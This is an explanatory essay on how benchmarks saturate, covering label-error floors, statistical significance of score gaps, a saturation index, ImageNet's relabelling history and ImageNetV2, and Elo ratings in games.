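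A classifier could reproduce wrong test labels because the training pages contain the same mistakes. A placeholder page that reads "image not available online" usually carries the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 called every such page in the test set an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels. At least 35% of the test pages also have a copy or near-copy among the training pages.

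Some of these "mistakes" may be the original annotators' conventions. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and much of the disagreement is about the vague border between letters and memos. A system can learn where the original annotators drew that border without getting better at sorting documents by type for people who draw it elsewhere.

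The faults in RVL-CDIP also lower systems' scores. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and removed the copies and other shortcuts, the 13 networks they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, can also lower a system's measured error below the floor set by wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and a system has memorised the labels for 40% of the items, including the wrong ones. If it answers all the other items correctly, its measured error is 3%.

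Known labelling mistakes can therefore help detect models that have been fitted to a benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score the answers of other models and often guide their training. On questions with a wrong answer key, one highly ranked reward model matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel could not tell whether its training data had included the test questions or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but neither explanation would indicate better judgement.

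Ushio and colleagues likewise suggest that a score better than the Bayes error may indicate training on the test set. Their CIFAR-10 example shows that the estimate of the Bayes error may be wrong instead. A similar puzzle arises on a small scale in MNIST. The crowd workers rejected 15 of its 10,000 test labels, but current methods' predictions differ from only about 13, so they must match at least two labels that people rejected. MNIST's labels record which digit the writer was asked to copy, so a label can be right even when people cannot read the digit.

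### Floors in fitted curves

A floor bends the curve of progress even on a logarithmic scale. Take the classifier whose true error starts at 28% and halves every two years, and test it on a set with 5% wrong labels and many possible answers:

| Year | True error | Measured error | −ln(measured error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 31.60% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 14% | 18.30% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 7% | 11.65% | 2.15 |
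| 6 | 3.5% | 8.33% | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.75% | 6.66% | 2.71 |

The last column would rise by 0.69 every two years if all the labels were right. Here it rises by 0.55, then 0.45, 0.34 and 0.22, and it can never pass 3.00, the value at 5%. In general, a measured error with a floor c follows

E(t) = c + a × e^(−kt)

and its negative logarithm rises at the rate k × (1 − c/E). When the measured error is twice the floor, the curve climbs at half the speed it would have without one. The classifier itself is improving as steadily as ever.

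Scaling laws relate a model's error to the data or computing power used to train it. They often add a constant like c to a power law, a curve that falls by the same proportion each time the data or computing power doubles. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes learning curves that end in an "irreducible error region" and names mislabelled items as one cause. Its curves reached that region only in toy problems and were still falling for real applications. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) projected how much data and computing power future systems would need. It relied on experts and earlier studies for the irreducible error when it set its accuracy targets.

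It's hard to estimate the floor while the error is still falling. Exactly one curve of the form above passes through the first three measured errors in the table, and its floor is 5%. But on a test of 4,000 items, chance alone typically shifts an error rate like the third by about half a percentage point. If the third measured error were 11.15% instead of 11.65%, the fitted floor would be 2.8%, and if it were 12.15%, the fitted floor would be 6.9%. Using a different type of curve, such as a power law, would also change the estimate.

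More data would reduce that uncertainty, but the fitted constant would still include anything else that stops the error from falling. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) found that the error levelled off because of a deficiency in how the networks learned, not because of noise in the data or networks too limited to represent the answer. It concludes that deep learning may be far from the lowest error it could reach. A constant fitted to such a plateau reflects the training method used, so a better method could push the error below it with the same labels.

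## When can a benchmark no longer tell the best systems apart?

Even when every label in a benchmark is correct, chance can decide which of two good systems scores higher if the benchmark has too few items. Suppose two image classifiers sort the same 1,000 photographs, and one gets 93% right and the other 91%. Another 1,000 photographs from the same source would give slightly different scores and might reverse the order.

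### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a standard formula from statistics to benchmark scores. If a system gets a share s of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an endless supply of similar items. The two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. The first classifier's standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so its long-run accuracy is probably between 91.4% and 94.6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

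If each classifier had its own test set, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.2 points. The gap of 2 points is 1.7 times that. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck produces a gap that large between equally good systems only about one time in twenty. So these two totals don't show that the first classifier is better.

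The methods that set MNIST records in 2012 and 2013 misread 23 and 21 of the test's 10,000 images, for error rates of 0.23% and 0.21%. Luck alone typically changes each count by nearly five images and the difference between the counts by six or seven, which is more than the two images separating these records. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), which reported the 23 errors, called this the first time an artificial method had come close to the human error rate of about 0.2%. The remaining gap was about three images, and some of the 23 had wrong labels.

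As error rates approach zero, the gap between two systems shrinks faster than the random error in measuring it. If the leader's error rate is E and a rival's is 2E on a test of n items, the gap is E and its standard error is about √(3E/n). The gap is therefore about √(nE/3) standard errors wide, where nE is the number of mistakes the leader makes. For the gap to be significant at the 5% level, the test has to be long enough for the leader to make about 12 mistakes. Each time both error rates halve, the test needs twice as many items to tell the systems apart.

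### Comparing answers item by item

The calculation for separate tests understates how well a benchmark can tell two systems apart when both answer the same items. The two classifiers get many of the same photographs wrong, and these don't show which is better. In the example, the first classifier makes 70 mistakes and the second 90. If both get the same 65 photographs wrong, then only the first is right on 25 photographs, only the second is right on 5, and they tie on the other 970.

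If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would come up about three times in 10,000. The totals were inconclusive, but the individual answers are strong evidence for the first classifier. In general, the paired standard error is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores across items. Here it is 0.8, which cuts the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.5.

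The coin-toss calculation is called McNemar's exact test. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) used it to compare two language models whose accuracies differed by 14.3 points on a small set of German questions. If the models had been equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time, so the gap could easily have been luck.

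By the same test, a new MNIST record must beat the old one by at least six images to be significant, because five disagreements that all favour the same system have a one-in-sixteen chance of happening by luck. *MNIST-NET10* (Tabik, Alvear-Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) lists later records of 19, 17 and 13 errors and adds its own of 10. None of those steps reaches six images. The whole fall from 21 errors to 10 may still be real, but its significance depends on which images each system misread, and the totals don't show that. If the 2020 system misread only images that the 2013 system had also misread, luck would produce such a difference about one time in 1,000. If the two misread entirely different images, the difference isn't significant.

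Language models add another source of random variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure this variation separately from the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if two models each solve about half the problems in a single run, their total scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging each model's results over many attempts. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps so much because, once models are compared problem by problem, the variation between attempts is usually larger than the remaining variation between questions.

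Some benchmarks of long, difficult tasks have very few items, perhaps because nobody can pass such tasks by guessing. Wang accepts that a model can show something by solving a single important open problem. But once models pass some tasks and fail others, luck affects their scores as it does on any other short test. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of at least 5 points. Its published error bars are based on repeated runs of the same tasks, so they don't account for luck in the choice of tasks.

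### How many items are enough?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × v/δ²

items, where v is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on an item. With right-or-wrong scoring, v is close to the share of items on which the systems disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, it takes about 860 items to detect a 3-point gap and about 7,800 to detect a 1-point gap. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests.

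These numbers assume that items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

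Comparing many systems on a leaderboard also makes false alarms more likely. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions and found at least one "significant" gap in 19% of the runs. The paper also compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Although these scores were far from the ceiling, only five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, and only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

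### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use the standard error to calculate how saturated a benchmark is:

1. Take the five highest scores on the leaderboard. Call the best s₁ and the fifth s₅.
2. Replace the number of items n with a smaller "effective" size, n^α. The default α is 0.5, so 1,000 items count as about 32.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n^α).
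4. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Saturation is "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to just under 0.3, "moderate" from 0.3 to just under 0.7, "high" from 0.7 to just under 0.9, and "very high" from 0.9 up.

The second step is there because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. But the choice of α matters a great deal. If the best system scores 93% and the fifth 90% on 1,000 items, the results are:

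| α | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.4 points | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 7.0 points | 0.43 | 0.83 | high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.41 | 0.003 | very low |

The scores are the same in every row. In general, the index at α = 1 equals the index at α = 0.5 raised to the power √n, so the two settings disagree most on large tests. Akhtar and colleagues give the inputs for five of their benchmarks, from which one can work out both versions:

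| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 | 8.7 |

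The order is the same in both columns, but LiveCodeBench, a programming test, drops from high saturation to very low. The pattern is similar across all 60 benchmarks in the paper's sensitivity analysis. The rankings at the two settings have a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. Fourteen stay in the same category when α changes from 0.5 to 0, and 29 stay when the index uses the top three scores instead of the top five. Akhtar and colleagues point out that most of the moves are to a neighbouring category. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks depends heavily on α.

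Neither α = 0.5 nor α = 1 fits the usual meaning of a statistical tie. At α = 0.5, a test with 1,000 items counts as highly saturated even if the first and fifth systems are 3.4 ordinary standard errors apart, and with 10,000 items the limit is about 6. At α = 1, the categories are too strict. If five equally good systems take a test and their scores vary independently, the highest and lowest will typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart, which gives an index of 0.07, or "low" saturation.

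Miller's figures for related questions suggest a realistic value for α. If DROP's standard error is three times the simple value, its 9,622 questions count as about 1,000 independent ones, so α is about 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.84 for MGSM and 0.97 for RACE-H, another reading test. At the default α of 0.5, DROP would count as only 98 questions. Three tests are too few to settle the value, but they suggest that the default exaggerates the uncertainty on large tests.

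The index also uses only total scores, so two systems that look tied on it may be easy to tell apart by comparing their answers to each item. Many leaderboards don't publish those answers.

The index cannot separate stagnation from saturation because it uses the best observed score as the benchmark's ceiling. The leader is therefore always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 30%. LiveBench, which gets regular updates, has the highest index in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this is stagnation, but the benchmark is still in their "very high saturation" category.

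For the same gap between scores, the formula gives a higher index when the scores are near 50%, because luck affects them most there. With 1,000 items and α = 0.5, scores of 52% and 49% give an index of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for scores of 93% and 90%.

### Which benchmarks saturate?

The team chose the 60 text benchmarks by reviewing 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It mainly kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date leaderboards, then added others to cover less common types. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the team analyzed 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, size, language and answer format. It compared groups of benchmarks and fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each property relates to the index while holding the others fixed.

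Age and test size had the most consistent relationships with saturation. The result for size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of test items. Scores of 93% and 90% give an index of 0.94 with 100 items, 0.83 with 1,000 and 0.56 with 10,000. Larger tests do separate systems better, but this follows from the standard error and doesn't depend on data from the 60 benchmarks.

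The team found no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended answers. This is one of the study's better-supported negative results, since the groups are similar in size and age. Templates, which generate many items from one pattern, made no detectable difference either, though only 14 benchmarks used them.

The evidence on private test sets is much weaker. The study did not find that they delay saturation, although they prevent developers from training on the test items. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list this protective effect as a myth. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were highly saturated, so if secrecy halved the risk, we would expect one highly saturated private benchmark instead of two. A sample of four is too small to detect that difference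 reliably.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others, and the paper's abstract presents expert curation as a source of resilience. However, the expert-written benchmarks were also newer, which may explain some or all of their advantage. Multilingual benchmarks had a similar advantage over English-only ones, which the team attributes mostly to their being newer.

The finding on age is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The rise in saturation with age is not statistically significant on its own, although age stands out as a predictor in the regression. Once the regression includes age, the number of citations a benchmark has received adds little to the prediction. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that saturation comes from cumulative exposure, as developers repeatedly tune their systems to the same test and its items leak into training data.

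*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) objects that comparing leaderboard scores does not directly show what in a dataset causes saturation. A multiple-choice test might saturate, for example, because the wording of the options gives away the answers. The link between a test's age and saturation may also have a simpler explanation. People wrote the older tests for weaker models, so the top scores would have bunched together as models improved, even if no developer had tuned a system to the tests.

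## What happened to image classification?

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the best error rate fell from just under 1% in 1998 to 0.1% in 2020, leaving almost no room for further improvement. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures, saturated some years later. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* compared a decade of classifiers on it. The best approach from before convolutional networks (neural networks that look for the same small patterns all over a picture) reached 85.6% accuracy, an early convolutional network 88.5%, and the best one of 2018 98.4%. Wrong labels could account for about a third of the remaining 1.6% error.

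ImageNet was much larger and more varied, and it took longer to saturate. Researchers have also examined its last few percentage points of error image by image, so we know unusually well which mistakes remained when the error rate stopped falling.

### The contest

The ImageNet contest was modeled on PASCAL VOC, which in 2010 had 20 kinds of object and 19,737 images. Russakovsky and colleagues scaled this up to 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog, and more than 1.4 million images, about 1.2 million of them for training. From 2012, the contest used the same 100,000 test images every year.

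| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 described each picture by features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges, and trained a fairly simple classifier on those. AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers, learned its own features from the raw pixels. The runner-up in 2012 still used designed features and got 26.2% wrong, slightly more than the previous year's winner. Most teams switched to convolutional networks within a year, and almost all had by 2014. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 with an error of 3.6%, and the winner of the last contest, in 2017, got 2.3% wrong. From 2010 to 2017, the winning error halved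 about every two years.

With 100,000 test pictures, chance had little effect on who won. In 2014, GoogLeNet's error was 6.7% and the runner-up's was 7.3%, and even their 99.9% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy any entry had achieved on each category between 2012 and 2014. It was 100% on 121 categories but 59% on the hardest one. The hard categories included water bottles, hooks, velvet and restaurants. Although the average accuracy was already 94.6%, they concluded that the dataset was "far from saturated".

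### One annotator's 5.1%

The usual figure for human top-5 error, 5.1%, comes from a single annotator because the task takes so much practice. He or she practised on other pictures, then spent about 25 hours on the test pictures. People who haven't learned the 1,000 categories forget that the right one exists, or can't tell one terrier from another. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people got between 11% and 26% of the pictures wrong, with a median of 19%.

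The annotator's error rate is also uncertain because it was measured on a sample of 1,500 pictures. The long-run rate could be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so the network with a reported error of 4.94% in 2015 had not clearly beaten even this one person.

The annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and did poorly on photographs with colour filters. The annotator also shared few mistakes with the second, less practised one. At least one of them was right on 97.6% of the 204 pictures they both labelled. If the pair could always have picked the better answer, their error rate on those pictures would have been half GoogLeNet's.

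### The plateau near 91%

Outside the contest, researchers usually report top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, whose labels are public. AlexNet scores 56.5% on them, and the best 2018 network in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* scores 82.9%. By 2021 the record was about 91%. The error rate fell at least as fast, proportionally, from 2018 to 2021 as it had from 2012 to 2018. Progress then nearly stopped in 2022, as Stanford HAI reported.

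Researchers still report the score. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a new effort to correct the validation labels, calls it the most universally reported metric in visual recognition. But people seem to put less effort into beating the record than they once did. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (September 2025) still described EVA-02, a network from 2023, as state of the art.

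### How many of the mistakes were real?

The best networks reach 91% accuracy, which leaves 4,500 validation pictures where their answers differ from the labels. Many of these pictures show several objects. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), top-1 accuracy is about ten points lower on pictures with several objects, and nearly a third of those pictures have a label that doesn't name the object people consider the main one.

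Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, made a new answer key for the whole validation set:

1. They collected candidate labels from 19 models, then narrowed these down to six models whose suggestions still covered 97% of the labels that experts had given to 256 pictures.
2. If all six models agreed with the original label, they kept it. That settled about half of the pictures.
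3. For each of the other 24,889, five crowd workers said which of the candidate labels applied.
4. A statistical model combined the answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed more reliable. For animals, which crowd workers often confuse, the original label counted as a sixth vote.

A picture could have several correct labels in the new key, and 3,163 pictures were dropped because they had none. Beyer and colleagues then scored ImageNet's original labels against the new key as if they were a model's answers, and 90.02% were correct. Two networks did slightly better, at 90.54% and 90.55%, and a combination of three networks reached 91.20%. The networks now agreed with people's judgments of what was in a picture more often than ImageNet's own labels did.

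The models had also become good at predicting which correct object the original label would name. More than three-quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They must have learned which objects ImageNet's labels tend to name, a skill that raises scores on the original labels but is useless for anything else. Each one-point gain on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

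Crowd workers make mistakes too, particularly with animals, so Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used trained reviewers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three members of the team judged all of the roughly 183,000 distinct answers that 72 networks had given for 40,683 pictures. The team wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. They found that about 18% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one right label.

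Multi-label accuracy counts a system's first guess as correct if it matches any accepted label. It is typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. Allowing five guesses is too generous for some pictures. For example, ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can list all five.

Five members of the team then trained for the task and labelled 1,000 of the ImageNet pictures, with 100 example pictures per category to consult. Their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, against 95.5% for the best network. The best person's lead over that network was barely statistically significant. All five beat the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature on this measure. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the five had helped write the test's rules and three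 of them had seen the pictures before. But the two who hadn't seen them also scored higher than the best network, one of them only slightly.

On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, four of the five people were right more than 98% of the time, and the best network was right 95% of the time. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

The measured error rate depends heavily on who reviews the labels. A large ResNeXt network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures has an error of 13.6% on the original labels, 10.3% on the crowd workers' labels and 4.5% on the experts' labels. The last figure comes from only 1,000 pictures, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. When Beyer and colleagues had people check the "mistakes" that remained under their new labels, a good share turned out to be correct answers or to involve pictures that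 non-experts couldn't judge.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake of one strong network, ViT-3B. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%, and 676 of its answers on the 20,000 validation pictures with expert labels were marked wrong. Five reviewers discussed each of these answers and settled it by agreement or a vote. In one case they identified the city from a bridge in the background, checked what its taxis looked like, and accepted the answer "taxi" for a plain yellow car.

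In 298 of the 676 cases, the reviewers decided that the network was right, the picture was unclear or the label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes, which put the network's multi-label accuracy at 97.9%. The reviewers rated about 41% of these mistakes as major, meaning that the answer would be obviously wrong to anyone who knew the categories. For example, the network called some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the 378 mistakes were confusions between similar things. A second network, Greedy Soups, had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9% and made 249 real mistakes, for a multi-label accuracy of 98.6%. Both networks scored higher than the best person from the earlier study, who scored 97.4%, although that person was still slightly better on objects.

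Most of the measured error came from the test. ViT-3B's error rate fell from 10.5% on the original labels to 2.1% after the review, so roughly four-fifths of its original error came from the labels and the one-label rule, and the rest came from the network. Obvious blunders made up less than one percentage point. For Greedy Soups, the error rate fell from 9.1% to 1.4%, so about 85% of its original error came from the test.

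These shares probably make the networks look better than they are, because the reviewers checked only the answers marked wrong, as most auditors of answer keys do. Multi-label scoring is also lenient, since it accepts a fence in the background as well as the bride in front of it. But some of the test's faults are worse than ambiguity. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the validation pictures are also in the training set, where every one has a different label. ViT-3B matched the validation label on only 42.5% of these pictures, and the mismatches account for almost a percentage point of its top-1 error.

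A review like this takes experts a long time, so *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to sort the errors of 962 models. The program gives each error the mildest explanation that fits. It first checks for overlapping categories (an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker") and missing labels, then for confusions within 161 groups of similar categories. Next it checks for objects that have no ImageNet category, unusual examples, and guesses from the surroundings, such as "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains. It counts any remaining errors as model failures.

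Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Of the errors that remained under multi-label scoring, confusions between similar categories explained up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for artefacts. More accurate models also made milder errors, with a smaller share left unexplained. For artefacts, that share fell about three times as steeply once top-1 accuracy passed 80%. Raw accuracy therefore understated how much the strongest models had improved.

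The trend in severe failures is more reliable than their number, because the program always chooses the mildest possible explanation and so finds few of them. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes unexplained, while the human reviewers had rated about 155 as major. When it explained a mistake, it chose the same explanation as the reviewers 73% of the time.

### Did developers overfit to the test?

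By 2018, researchers had been comparing networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested whether the gains carried over to other pictures by building a new test set, ImageNetV2. Its pictures came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and had upload dates from about the same time. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each picture belonged to its category. The 10,000 pictures in the new set were then chosen so that the shares of workers who said yes matched those for the original pictures. The paper also built a new test set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 in a similar way.

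Every model did worse on the new pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell by as much as the field had gained in about five years. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The test sets are too large for chance to explain these drops.

But the ranking hardly changed, and this is the main evidence against overfitting. Later networks are the product of more tuning on the old pictures. If the tuning had only fitted them to those pictures, they would have gained on the old test and stood still on the new one. Instead, the accuracies on ImageNet followed a straight line:

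new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old test brought 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10 it brought 1.69.

The slope overstates how well progress carried over, because the old scores are nearer the ceiling, where a point is harder to gain. Between AlexNet and the best network, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.32 on the old ImageNet test and by 1.20 on the new one. Almost all of the progress therefore carried over, though the difference leaves room for a little overfitting. The paper also points out that overfitting could have made every model lose about the same number of points, which would leave the slope unchanged.

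The scores fell largely because of how the team selected the pictures. When the team instead chose the pictures that the most crowd workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. Both sets of pictures were correctly labelled, but scores on them differed by 14 points, about as much as the full range of scores among convolutional networks since AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a slight flaw in the matching. Each picture had only about ten votes, so the measured share was noisy. A Flickr search returns many mediocre pictures, and some get seven votes out of ten by luck. ImageNet's pictures had already survived one selection, so seven votes for one of them were more likely to be deserved. The new set therefore contained harder pictures than its makers had intended. Correcting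 for this explained all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop. Pictures with several objects may explain some of the rest. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that models' top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 is consistently higher on pictures with a single correct label, so a larger share of pictures with several objects would lower the scores.

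The new pictures were no harder for people. On ImageNetV2, the five trained members of Shankar and colleagues' team scored within one point of their accuracy on ImageNet, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points even under multi-label scoring. The drop therefore still reveals a weakness in how those networks handle slightly unusual pictures, but it isn't a sign that the progress was illusory.

ImageNetV2 can't detect every kind of overfitting. Its makers copied ImageNet's labelling procedure as closely as they could, so a network that had learned the quirks of that procedure would keep much of its advantage on the new test. Beyer and colleagues found this problem by relabelling ImageNet, a method better suited to detecting it. Developers seem to have fitted their networks more to ImageNet's labels than to its pictures.

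### After ImageNet

Some researchers turned to a harder task, object detection, in which a system has to find every object of the listed kinds and draw a box around each. A box usually counts only if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Missed objects and false alarms both lower the score, which is called average precision. ImageNet's detection contest began in 2013 with a winning score of 22.6%, when the best classifiers had already reached 88% accuracy. The 2014 winner scored 43.9%. Part of that gain came from extra training data, but one team's improved method raised its score by almost six points on the same data. COCO, a newer collection with 2.5 million outlined objects, then provided a larger test of detection.

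Other tests require models to identify what happens in a video, or to answer questions about a picture that a category name couldn't answer. Current models still have room to improve on these questions, as most models in the HumanVQA study did no better than people who weren't rushed. DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017, kept ImageNet's pictures but measured how long a system took to train to a fixed top-5 accuracy of 93%.

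Researchers also began to train models without ImageNet's labels. A vision-language model learns from pictures with accompanying text, and can then pick whichever of the 1,000 category names best fits a new picture. It has less opportunity to learn ImageNet's labelling habits. One such model, CoCa, was among the four strong models that Vasudevan and colleagues used to build ImageNet-M, a set of 68 pictures on which at least three of the four had made major mistakes. CoCa had the lowest overall accuracy of the four, 94.2% under multi-label scoring, but it got 24 of the 68 right, more than any of the others. A version of CoCa with additional training on ImageNet got 42 right, so the paper that introduced ImageNet-M already reported a model that solved more than half of it.

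Several other successors also consist of pictures that models fail on. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50-type networks misclassified. ImageNet-Hard draws on several ImageNet-like collections and keeps only pictures that none of the tested models classified correctly with any of the zooms or crops tried. ImageNet-D uses artificially generated pictures that four models misclassified.

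This way of choosing pictures also collects label errors. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong, and a network misidentifies 2% of the correctly labelled pictures and never matches a wrong label. It is then marked wrong on 6.9% of the pictures, and almost three-quarters of those are mislabelled. A new test made from those pictures would have mostly wrong labels unless someone checked them again.

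*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A for faulty labels, and notes that the makers of several such sets had seen them among the pictures they kept. It cites an estimate that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that ImageNet's annotation errors carry over directly into test sets derived from it. A low score on one of these sets can therefore mean that models still can't recognise the pictures, or that the set has inherited the errors that helped make ImageNet scores level off.

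## Do games run out in the same way?

Games need no answer key because their rules determine who won, so wrong labels cannot hold a chess program's score below 100% as they do on ImageNet. But win rates still have a ceiling, because a program that already beats an opponent in 99 games out of 100 can win only one more, however much stronger it becomes.

The organisers of a chess tournament can bring in a stronger opponent, whereas a photograph test has a fixed set of photographs. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human chess players, puts results against many different opponents on one scale.

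### The Elo formula

If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Turning the formula round gives the rating gap that a score implies:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S))

An Elo gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds S/(1 − S), where S is the expected score. A score of 99% gives odds of 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is 1.9956, so the gap is about 798 points. A score of 99.9% implies a gap of about 1,200 points.

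If a program plays only one opponent, converting its win rate to Elo adds no information. One loss in 100 games is compatible with a lead of anywhere from about 500 to 1,440 Elo points. Between evenly matched players, 100 games without draws determine the gap to within about 70 points either way. Developers therefore need opponents of similar strength to measure a strong program well.

Suppose each new version of a program scores 75% against the version before it:

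| Version | Score against the previous version | Rating above version 1 | Score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 191 | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 382 | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 573 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 75% | 763 | 98.8% |
| 6 | 75% | 954 | 99.6% |

The last upgrade raises the win rate against version 1 by less than one percentage point, but it adds as many Elo points as the first upgrade did.

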